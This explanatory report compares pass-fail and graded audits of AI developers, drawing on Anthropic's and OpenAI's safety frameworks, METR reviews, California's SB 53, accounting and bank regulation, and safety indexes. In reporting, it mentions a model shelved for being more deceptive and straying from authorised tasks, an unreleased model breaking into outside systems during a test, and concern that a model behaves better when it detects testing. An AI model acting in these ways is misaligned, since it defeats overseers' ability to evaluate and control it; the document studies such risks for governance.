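Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, which Anthropic reported in a document published with the model, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. The model clearly helped participants write better plans, but producing a working weapon takes much more than a good plan.

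Anthropic announced that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold. It said it had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for this one. Its policy required it to treat such a model as if the model had passed the threshold. Anthropic released the model on 22 May with ASL-3 safeguards, including stronger protection against theft of the model weights and automatic filters to block help with weapons.

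Under this rule, Anthropic treated a model as having reached the threshold when tests couldn't settle the question. If the model was actually below the threshold, Anthropic spent money on unnecessary security and its filters blocked some harmless biology questions. The opposite default could have given an attacker real help if the model was dangerous. But without reading Anthropic's explanation, someone who knows that ASL-3 is active can't tell whether the tests showed the model to be dangerous or were inconclusive.

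The default also settles only the first question. Anthropic's published history of the policy (2026) records a change to the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it. A cautious rule about thresholds gives less protection if the company can loosen the safeguards that the threshold triggers.

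OpenAI adopted a similar default. In December 2025, it was planning as though new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025). Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that a model is meant to reach before it gets to a Critical level. When a model reaches one, staff assess how close it is to the Critical level and prepare a response. If they decide that the model is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, they may move the alert threshold. That makes sense when a test has proved too easy, but it lets the company change what triggers its own assessment.

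By early 2026, Anthropic was struggling to apply its threshold for AI that automates AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users' work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than the previous one. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy containing the threshold.

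### From fixed commitments to argued judgements

Under the if-then commitments in Anthropic's earlier policy, if a model reached a threshold, the company would either have specified safeguards in place or hold the model back. Since version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

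Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plans differ most on automated research. It recommends that any developer whose models reach this threshold make a strong argument that even attackers backed by major states couldn't steal or misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models for bad behaviour and publish what it finds. Since these are mostly activities, an auditor could confirm that Anthropic had carried them out without establishing that its models met the recommended level of safety.

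Anthropic gives two main reasons for the change. The first is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The second is that AI is developing too fast for the company to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough.

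Critics saw the change as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, charges that many people had relied on the old commitments in making important decisions. The employee who led the rewrite partly concedes the point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, acknowledging that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause under some conditions whatever others did, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But the employee defends the change, in part on the grounds that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. GovAI also sides with Anthropic, with reservations. It thinks honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't keep, but that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies react.

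The critics are right that the commitment is weaker. Anthropic says the old policy promised to reduce its models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. The strongest remaining promise to delay applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In that case, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic remains free to pause at other times. It is unknown whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise under pressure, because it says the situation that worried it had not yet arisen.

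The new policy relies heavily on two kinds of document. Frontier Safety Roadmaps set goals that are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic publicly grades its own progress toward them. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, the company argues for a conclusion about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, into eight numbered claims and attaches a likelihood to many of them. One claim is that models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden abilities, and another is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely".

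These words form a rough scale, and Anthropic's ratings have moved along it. Its rating of misalignment risk rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a commentator's summary. The rating for existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons also worsened, after the company disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its filters for eleven months. A list of models cleared for release would have shown neither change. But the policy doesn't say which rating would stop a release. Anthropic has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer then decide.

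OpenAI moved in a similar direction with *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which introduced safety cases, a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Each review still ends in a decision on whether to proceed, but the auditor's job changes. An auditor can check an if-then rule by comparing a test score with the threshold and looking for the promised safeguard. An auditor who checks only that a safety case exists learns little about the model, because the case can be complete and on time but still wrong.

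### Why OpenAI released one Astra model and shelved the next

Two decisions by OpenAI in September 2026 show that a model's risk level does not by itself determine whether the model is released. The company released GPT-6 Astra although it had rated the model Critical for cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to a Reuters account of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

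GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. Capability thresholds alone would not have caught this problem, because they measure what a model is able to do. OpenAI didn't launch the model because it fell short of the company's standard, and that is better evidence that the standard works than any number of passes. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself, so outsiders can't infer from this one failure how bad a model has to be before the company holds it back. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

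An incident can also stop work before anyone applies a release standard. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a cybersecurity test. It also started rewriting its safety framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

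### How SB 53 makes a framework enforceable

A company can normally break its own policy without breaking the law, but since the start of 2026 California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, while public bodies check what the companies say about it. Without a mandatory audit, journalists, employees and watchdog groups may be the first to notice a breach.

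The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times that year (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI had published a framework for the purposes of the law, in which it promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to place the model in one of three tiers for each. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them.

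OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it publishes its findings in the safety documents that accompany each model. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. Ratings under that framework might substitute for the promised tier for cyberattacks, but the Midas Project points out that the framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may also have assigned tiers privately, in which case the dispute would be about what it had to publish.

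The Midas Project has made an allegation, and only a court can find a violation and impose the penalty of up to $1 million. Even so, the case shows that a broken promise is easy to detect when the promised result is specific and anyone can look for it. OpenAI had promised such a result for every new model, so the Midas Project could check for it without knowing whether Astra belonged in tier two or tier three.

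The dispute also shows that the policy a company follows can be separate from the document that legally binds it. OpenAI (2026) presented its *Frontier Governance Framework* as an explanation of how its practices fit the law, while the Preparedness Framework continued to define how it manages the most serious risks. Anthropic also uses separate compliance frameworks where legal requirements differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy. An auditor hired to check the legal document could give a favourable finding without examining the policy that staff use to decide on a release.

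### How outside reviewers word their conclusions

Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review. In the first, a compliance review held about once a year, a third party checks whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures but does not assess "substantive outcomes". In the second, reviewers judge the argument in a Risk Report. They must address whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with it, and how the company could reduce the risk, but the policy sets no pass mark or scale. This second review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one at any time.

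Most of the published reviews come from METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The reviews began with a trial run in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk from misaligned behaviour by the company's models to be very low but not fully negligible, and METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low.

METR's later reviews separate the size of the risk from the quality of the company's argument. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis. Its main worry was that the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better than usual. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for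 weeks without a major incident.

METR (2026) was harsher in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It again agreed with the company's conclusion, this time that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

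A single verdict would have lost this distinction. If METR had judged only the level of risk, Anthropic would have passed both times, and nobody would have learned that one of the arguments didn't hold up. If it had judged only the argument, a failure in May could have suggested that the model was dangerous. Reviewers can avoid this problem by giving separate findings on the risk and the argument, each of which could be a simple yes or no.

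The reviews also vary in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) calls the October review for METR relatively lightweight because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They state this limit separately from their findings, so readers can see how much assurance the review offers.

#### A threshold of 2 and an estimate of 1.97

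METR's next review, in November, concerned a threshold that includes a number. Under Anthropic's current policy, models cross the automated-research threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain, as in the policy's example, the threshold is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

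In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. The company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. With the ninefold baseline, a factor of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. The measurements are far too uncertain to settle such a small difference.

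In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". A plausible crossing would have counted under the rule Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because the company had to treat a threshold as reached unless it could rule that out. The current wording requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling, and accepts plausibility only for the claim that automation caused it, so the same evidence might not count as a crossing now.

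Anthropic has since told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it already has. She relies on METR's finding that the company's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. The policy instead uses the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed significantly to the research as its baseline. Outsiders can't easily resolve the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

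## The case for a pass-fail verdict

The case for a pass-fail verdict starts from the yes-or-no decision that follows an audit. A regulator lets a model onto the market or keeps it off, a hospital buys a diagnostic system or doesn't, and a court decides whether a developer broke the law. Conditions and penalties can vary in degree, but someone has to make that decision first. If the auditor gives a B instead of a pass or fail, the regulator or buyer still has to decide whether a B is good enough, usually with less access to the evidence than the auditor had.

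A clear threshold also helps the company. Engineers who must get a model to refuse at least 95% of a fixed set of dangerous requests know their target and can check their progress before the audit. A judge can enforce the rule by comparing the measured rate with the threshold. Thresholds set in words, such as the "acceptable" risk in Google DeepMind's framework, don't offer this advantage.

Companies can present a graded report favourably much more easily than a verdict of "fail". A developer that receives three-level opinions on forty commitments, for example, could announce that it fully or partly met 38 of them without mentioning that the two it failed concerned biological weapons.

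A middle grade can also make an unacceptable risk look tolerable. Suppose a developer's filters block requests for help with weapons in English but not in other languages. An auditor might reasonably call the safeguard "partially compliant", which sounds like half the protection, but it may offer almost none against an attacker who can use a translation program.

Finally, every extra grade adds a boundary for auditees to argue over. Suppose an auditor scores developers from 0 to 100, and any score could plausibly be three points too low. With a single bar at 80, only developers up to three points below it can credibly argue for a better result. With five grades and boundaries at 20, 40, 60 and 80, developers up to three points below any boundary can. If scores are spread evenly, the share of developers with a credible case rises from about 3% to 12%. But a company usually loses less by dropping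 one grade than by failing, so it has less reason to dispute the result. A single bar also concentrates the pressure at one score, and bunching just above the bar is a known problem.

### Why the EU wants one answer for every country

Trade between member states is a further reason for a single verdict in EU product law. European countries long blocked one another's goods by applying their own technical rules. In the *Cassis de Dijon* case of 1979, the European Court of Justice ruled that West Germany couldn't keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur for containing too little alcohol. After that, countries normally had to admit products that another member state allowed on its market, but they could still make exceptions for reasons such as public health, so safety rules remained an obstacle. Governments tried to agree on detailed common rules for each type of product, but this took years,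 partly because every government had a veto.

In 1985 the member states of the European Community adopted the New Approach. European law would set the essential safety requirements, standards bodies would work out the technical details, and every country would have to admit products that met the requirements, which now carry the CE mark. The AI Act follows the same model, so a member state generally can't use its own rules on the same risks to keep out a high-risk system that conforms to the Act.

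With a pass-fail verdict, governments negotiate the minimum once, when they write the law. If assessors graded hiring software from A to E, one country might admit only systems with an A or B while another accepted a C, and a developer would have to satisfy each country separately. Governments would also have a reason to dispute grades from assessors in other countries.

This argument applies to the right to sell a product, not to everything a buyer might want to know. Refrigerators sold in the EU have a CE mark and an energy label that runs from A to G. A country can't use a poor energy grade to ban a refrigerator that meets the EU's minimum requirements, so the grades inform buyers without affecting market access. National authorities can still restrict a CE-marked product that turns out to be dangerous, and the European Commission can review whether the restriction was justified.

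### How the US audit regulator kept its pass-fail opinion

Financial regulators have debated the same choice at length. The auditor of a US listed company gives an opinion on whether its accounts present its finances fairly "in all material respects". Accountants call this a pass-fail opinion, although an auditor can also qualify it by approving the accounts except for a particular problem. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally doesn't accept accounts with a qualified opinion, so this middle result usually counts as a fail.

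By 2010 many investors were dissatisfied with the auditor's report, which had changed little since the 1940s. Some thought a fuller report would have helped them before and during the 2008 financial crisis. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for these audits, began to consult investors, companies and auditors. In June 2011 it asked for comments on several possible changes, including an "auditor's discussion and analysis", in which auditors would give their own account of the audit and the company's financial statements.

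The board received 155 letters. The CFA Institute (2011), an association of investment professionals, wanted to keep the pass-fail opinion because it was "brief, clear, consistent and comparable". It explained that many investors mainly scan the report for departures from a clean opinion. But it also asked for auditors' materiality levels, their assessment of management's estimates, and any "close calls". In its surveys, 72% of respondents called the auditor's report important to their analysis, and 58% wanted more specific information about how the auditor reached the opinion.

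The Center for Audit Quality (2011), which represents the audit profession, also wanted to keep the pass-fail opinion, and defended the standard wording that critics dismissed as boilerplate. It compared the opinion to the certificates that chief executives sign for their companies' financial reports. The SEC prescribes the exact words and asks for a new certificate if an executive changes them, and the center did not think the fixed wording made the certificates less meaningful. It opposed making auditors an original source of information about the company, and warned that investors might have to sort through "dueling information" from auditors and management. It also wanted auditors' reports to focus on "the objective rather than the subjective".

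That November, a PCAOB official told an advisory group that other commenters also generally wanted to keep the pass-fail opinion (Hamilton, 2011). So investors and auditors mostly agreed on keeping the pass-fail verdict but disagreed about what should accompany it.

In August 2013 the board dropped the discussion and analysis, as Davis Polk's *PCAOB Proposes to Change Auditors’ Reports* (2013) explains, and proposed that auditors describe "critical audit matters" instead. After two more rounds of comments, it adopted the rule in June 2017. The final text, the PCAOB's *The Auditor's Report on an Audit of Financial Statements* (2017), defines a critical audit matter by three conditions:

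- The auditor told the company's audit committee about it, or had to.
- It relates to accounts or disclosures that are material to the financial statements.
- It involved "especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment".

An auditor may have to report a matter that was difficult to audit, such as a company's estimate of what a struggling subsidiary is worth. The auditor has to identify the matter, explain why it was difficult and how they dealt with it, and point to the relevant part of the accounts. They don't have to say whether the estimate was cautious or optimistic.

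Some commenters had asked for a "grade" for management's significant estimates and judgments, but the board refused. It thought that labels such as "aggressive", or an A or B for the accounts as a whole, would look precise but were "likely to be applied inconsistently because there is no framework for such assessments". It also feared that readers would take each grade as a separate assurance, and that the apparent precision would help people sue auditors and companies.

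Auditors who lack a framework for grading have a reason to write one first, but not to rule out grades permanently. The lack of a framework is still a serious problem for AI auditors, who have far less shared practice to draw on than accountants. Pass-fail criteria have the same problem when they are loosely worded.

Critics worried that even ungraded text could undermine the opinion, because readers might think the auditor had doubts about any difficult matter it described. The board responded by requiring every such report to state that critical audit matters do not alter the opinion "in any way". Investors and larger accounting firms mostly supported the rule, while many companies and audit committee members opposed it. Critics also questioned whether the new text would be useful and warned that it could expose auditors to lawsuits. The SEC approved the rule in October 2017 after receiving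 about 50 more comment letters, summarised in the Federal Register's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rules* (2017).

### What investors did with the added text

The requirement to report critical audit matters took effect for the largest companies in 2019 and for most others at the end of 2020. The PCAOB's *Further Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2022) found no systematic evidence of a reaction in share prices. Among the largest companies, the average number of matters per report fell from 1.69 in the first year to 1.43 in the third.

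The staff also surveyed 53 investors, of whom 57% had seen a critical audit matter, up from 31% of respondents two years earlier. Among those who had read them, 80% used them to identify risks at a company, even though share prices showed no general effect. Several investors wanted less generic wording and more about what the auditor's tests had found. These percentages are rough because there were so few respondents.

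Auditors spent about 1% to 2% of their hours on the new text. At smaller companies, audit fees rose by an estimated 3%. About a quarter of the lead auditors surveyed said that a company had changed its financial disclosures or other reports because of the requirement, mostly by adding detail or adjusting the wording. Very few of the auditors had changed their own audit procedures.

Burke and colleagues (2023) found similar results. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, they found that companies revised their footnotes in anticipation of the auditor's comments. They also found that the comments generally gave the market no new information, but that investors reacted negatively to unexpected ones.

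Another study, *Critical Audit Matters* (2022), examined whether investors misread longer disclosures as a sign of risk. Among the first large companies to report, those with more extensive disclosures had more volatile share prices. Investors may have misread the disclosures, as critics of the rule had feared. Or riskier companies may be harder to audit, which gives the auditor more to describe.

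The added text did little harm to the pass-fail opinion and gave most investors little they could trade on. This result may not carry over to AI. Large listed companies already publish long accounts that professional analysts study closely, so an auditor has little new to reveal. Outsiders know much less about how an AI developer tests and protects its models, so a few specific paragraphs from an auditor could be more useful to them.

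### Low bars and hidden margins

Companies can try to weaken a pass-fail rule by lobbying for a low threshold. Their employees help write the technical standards behind the CE mark, and under the Illinois law developers write the frameworks that auditors use to assess them. If every large developer already meets the threshold, the audit changes nothing, and each pass makes existing industry practice seem more legitimate.

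Grades don't remove this problem, because companies can lobby just as hard over the requirements for an A. A single minimum at least gives critics one standard to challenge, and legislators can raise it more easily if it is a published number than if it depends on assessors' private judgment of what is adequate.

The complaint that a bare verdict hides the margin is harder to answer. If a model must refuse 95% of dangerous requests to pass, a model that answers 49 in every 1,000 passes, and so does a model that answers one in every 1,000. A buyer who sees only the verdict can't tell which is safer, so improving the weaker model wouldn't make it more attractive to that buyer.

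Steven Harris, a PCAOB board member, made a similar complaint about audits of company accounts when he voted for the new rule. In the PCAOB's *Statement on Adoption of an Auditing Standard on the Auditor’s Report*, he called the old auditor's report "a largely uninformative pass-fail report". Publishing the measurements beside the verdict would answer this complaint for refusal rates. But a judgement about whether a company's safety culture is good enough may have no measurements behind it. Critical audit matters don't solve this problem, because they describe what was hard to audit, not how narrowly the company passed. The "close calls" that the CFA Institute asked for would have come closer to showing that margin.

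### When a fail is too costly to issue

An assessor may hesitate to issue a failing verdict that would do great damage, such as one that would force a developer to withdraw an AI model that hospitals and banks already use. The assessor might then interpret the criteria for a pass too loosely, especially if the developer chose the assessor and is paying for the audit.

The threat of a failing verdict can work even if the assessor never issues one. Companies usually correct material errors in their accounts before the auditor signs, since they know the SEC is unlikely to accept anything but a clean opinion. A lack of failing verdicts may therefore mean the system is working. But outsiders see the same clean opinion whether the company fixed the problem or the auditor gave in.

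The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, once gave large banks a pass-fail verdict with serious consequences, but later dropped it. After the 2008 crisis, it began testing whether the largest banks could keep lending through a severe recession. Under a rule adopted in 2011, it assessed each bank's plan for its capital, the financial cushion that absorbs losses, in two ways. The quantitative assessment estimated whether the bank would have enough capital in a crisis, and the qualitative one examined whether its planning was sound, including its assumptions and its ability to identify risks. The Fed could object on either ground, and it published its objections and the reasons for them. A bank that received an objection couldn't pay dividends or buy back shares without the Fed's permission.

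The Fed used this power in 2014, when it objected to Citigroup's plan on qualitative grounds even though the bank had passed the quantitative test. Citigroup's shares fell the next day. The Fed also objected to the plan of Deutsche Bank's US business in 2018.

In March 2019 the Fed's board voted 4 to 1 to phase out the qualitative objection. The change immediately exempted 13 of that year's 18 banks, according to regreport.info's *For 13 big financial firms, Fed won’t use ‘qualitative objection’* (2019). According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2019), the Fed made the change because banks had improved their planning and risk management and held much more capital, and because supervisors had new ways to assess them, including a new rating system. The Fed credited the objection with focusing banks' attention and improving their planning, and it temporarily kept the objection for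 banks newer to the process.

Outside commenters warned that an unexpected public objection could cause "market events" that harmed a bank, and wanted supervisors to handle weak planning through their usual channels. Two commenters wanted to keep the objection, one because it helped ensure that banks used reliable data in their stress tests. The Federal Reserve reported that by January 2021 every bank covered by the rule had passed the required number of qualitative evaluations, and it removed the objection from the rule.

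This history gives only limited support to the claim that a verdict with serious consequences goes unused. The Fed had been willing to fail one of the country's largest banks, and it said the objection had worked. Worries about markets may have influenced the decision, but the stated reasons don't show it. The loss to the public is more certain, because the new ratings are confidential, though their four grades let supervisors distinguish between banks more finely than a pass-fail verdict did.

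The Fed changed the quantitative test in 2020. The ABA Banking Journal reported that the new rule "effectively ends" the test's pass-fail nature and replaces it with a "stress capital buffer", an extra amount of capital that is larger for banks that do worse in the test. The Fed could make this change because it measures a bank's projected losses in dollars and can require capital in the same unit. To scale a developer's obligations in this way, an AI regulator would first need a measure of risk and a reliable estimate of how much each safeguard reduces it.

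## The case for graded findings

If a demanding pass-fail audit failed every AI developer, a hospital choosing between two of them would learn nothing about which was more careful. The same would be true if the regulator lowered the standard until they all passed. Grades would distinguish the two companies because they show how far each one is from good practice.

Grades also reward improvement well below the pass mark. If the pass mark is 80 out of 100, a developer that climbs from 30 to 60 in a year fails a pass-fail audit both times, even though it may have hired a security team and started testing its models before release. Published grades would let it show customers and regulators its progress, though that helps only if they pay attention to grades.

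Grades can also make it easier to report a weakness early. Suppose a developer's staff investigate incidents promptly but rarely write down what they learned. Few auditors would fail the developer for that, but an auditor with a five-point scale can give it a 4 instead of a 5 for incident handling. Managers can then fix the habit before it contributes to a more serious problem.

### Twelve safety frameworks, scored

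The idea of grading safety frameworks goes back to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung. They proposed seven criteria, each graded from A to F, so that companies could see where to improve and outsiders could compare frameworks. They did not grade any companies.

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, have since scored twelve companies' frameworks using a more detailed method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, a framework receives one of seven scores, from 0% if it never mentions the practice to 100% if it sets an exemplary standard. A score of 50% means a structured approach with important gaps. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked them for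 consistency.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong, and risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures risk. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and governance covers who makes and checks decisions. The table shows the five highest overall scores and the lowest.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
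|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

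Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company has since replaced. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the most risk they are willing to accept, so all of them would have failed a pass-fail check with a pass mark of 50%. A company could state its tolerance as a number of deaths for biological risks or a sum of money for cyberattacks, or describe a scenario it would not accept. Most rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" instead.

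Companies could object that an industry this young can't meet standards that aviation took decades to develop. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage, but they point out that a company that matched the highest existing score on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median (last row of the table). The gap between the highest score and the median is widest in governance. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. Other companies could copy that arrangement without waiting for new research, but they would not have learned of it from a list of twelve fails.

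#### Do the scores reward good writing?

A more serious objection is that the researchers scored only documents. A careful company with a brief policy could score lower than a careless company with a detailed one. The researchers give the example of xAI, whose framework had promised to share evaluation results, but which released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document describing a model's tests. They also checked whether a framework describes a practice, not whether the practice is good, so a company can earn credit for a capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

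The researchers reply that a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold the company to account, so a vague one is inadequate whatever the company does in private. For the same reason, they score "we may consider" lower than "we will". This is a good reason to treat the scores as grades for frameworks, but not as grades for safety. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this assessment because it made more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release, but groups that also looked at research and model documentation put Google DeepMind well ahead.

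The weights are also open to dispute. With equal weights, Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point. If risk identification counted double, OpenAI would lead:

OpenAI: (2 × 32 + 28 + 38 + 35) / 5 = 33.0%

Anthropic: (2 × 26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 5 = 32.6%

No correct set of weights exists to settle which company deserves first place, but Cohere would rank below Anthropic under any weighting because it scored lower on all four dimensions. Small gaps in a weighted score mean little, but large ones often remain after any reasonable change in the weights. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks, so critics can substitute their own judgements and recalculate.

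### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, grades companies more broadly. For the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. They used public documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a survey that five of the companies returned. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains:

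- **Risk assessment:** how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders test them too.
- **Current harms:** benchmark results, safety incidents, privacy and military use.
- **Safety frameworks:** the quality of the published policy, judged with indicators that SaferAI developed.
- **Existential safety:** plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
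- **Governance and accountability:** company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing:** openness about models, risks and incidents, and the company's positions on regulation.

Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies. Each expert graded only their assigned domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, with 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores.

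| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
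| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

The letters in the table are consistent with always rounding down, although the institute's text gives OpenAI a C+. Rounding to the nearest grade would raise Anthropic to a B- and xAI and DeepSeek to a D-, leaving Mistral as the only company with an F. The finding that three companies failed therefore depends partly on how the scores are rounded. Each boundary between letters works like a small pass mark, but the institute reduces this problem by also publishing the scores.

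#### What a change in grade means

Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A pass-fail audit that required a C to pass would have failed both companies both times, and its results would not have shown either change.

The cause of a change is harder to identify. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use. One expert joined the panel. xAI also did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition, so its lower grade could reflect worse conduct, less information or the new indicators. Reviewers cited conduct, including reports that people had used xAI's Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors.

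The institute gives its reviewers a grading scale based on absolute standards, so the best company doesn't automatically get an A, as it would in some ranking systems. No company got above a C+ overall, and none got above a D+ for existential safety, where one reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". But the reviewers choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether two reviewers meant the same thing by a C.

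One reviewer also worried that companies use such comparisons for "safety-washing", where they can market a product as safer than its rivals even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks. For example, a company that got a D+ for existential safety could truthfully advertise that it tied for first place.

#### Openness and safety

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It can't verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also left out some important practices, such as spending on security for model weights, because companies rarely disclose them.

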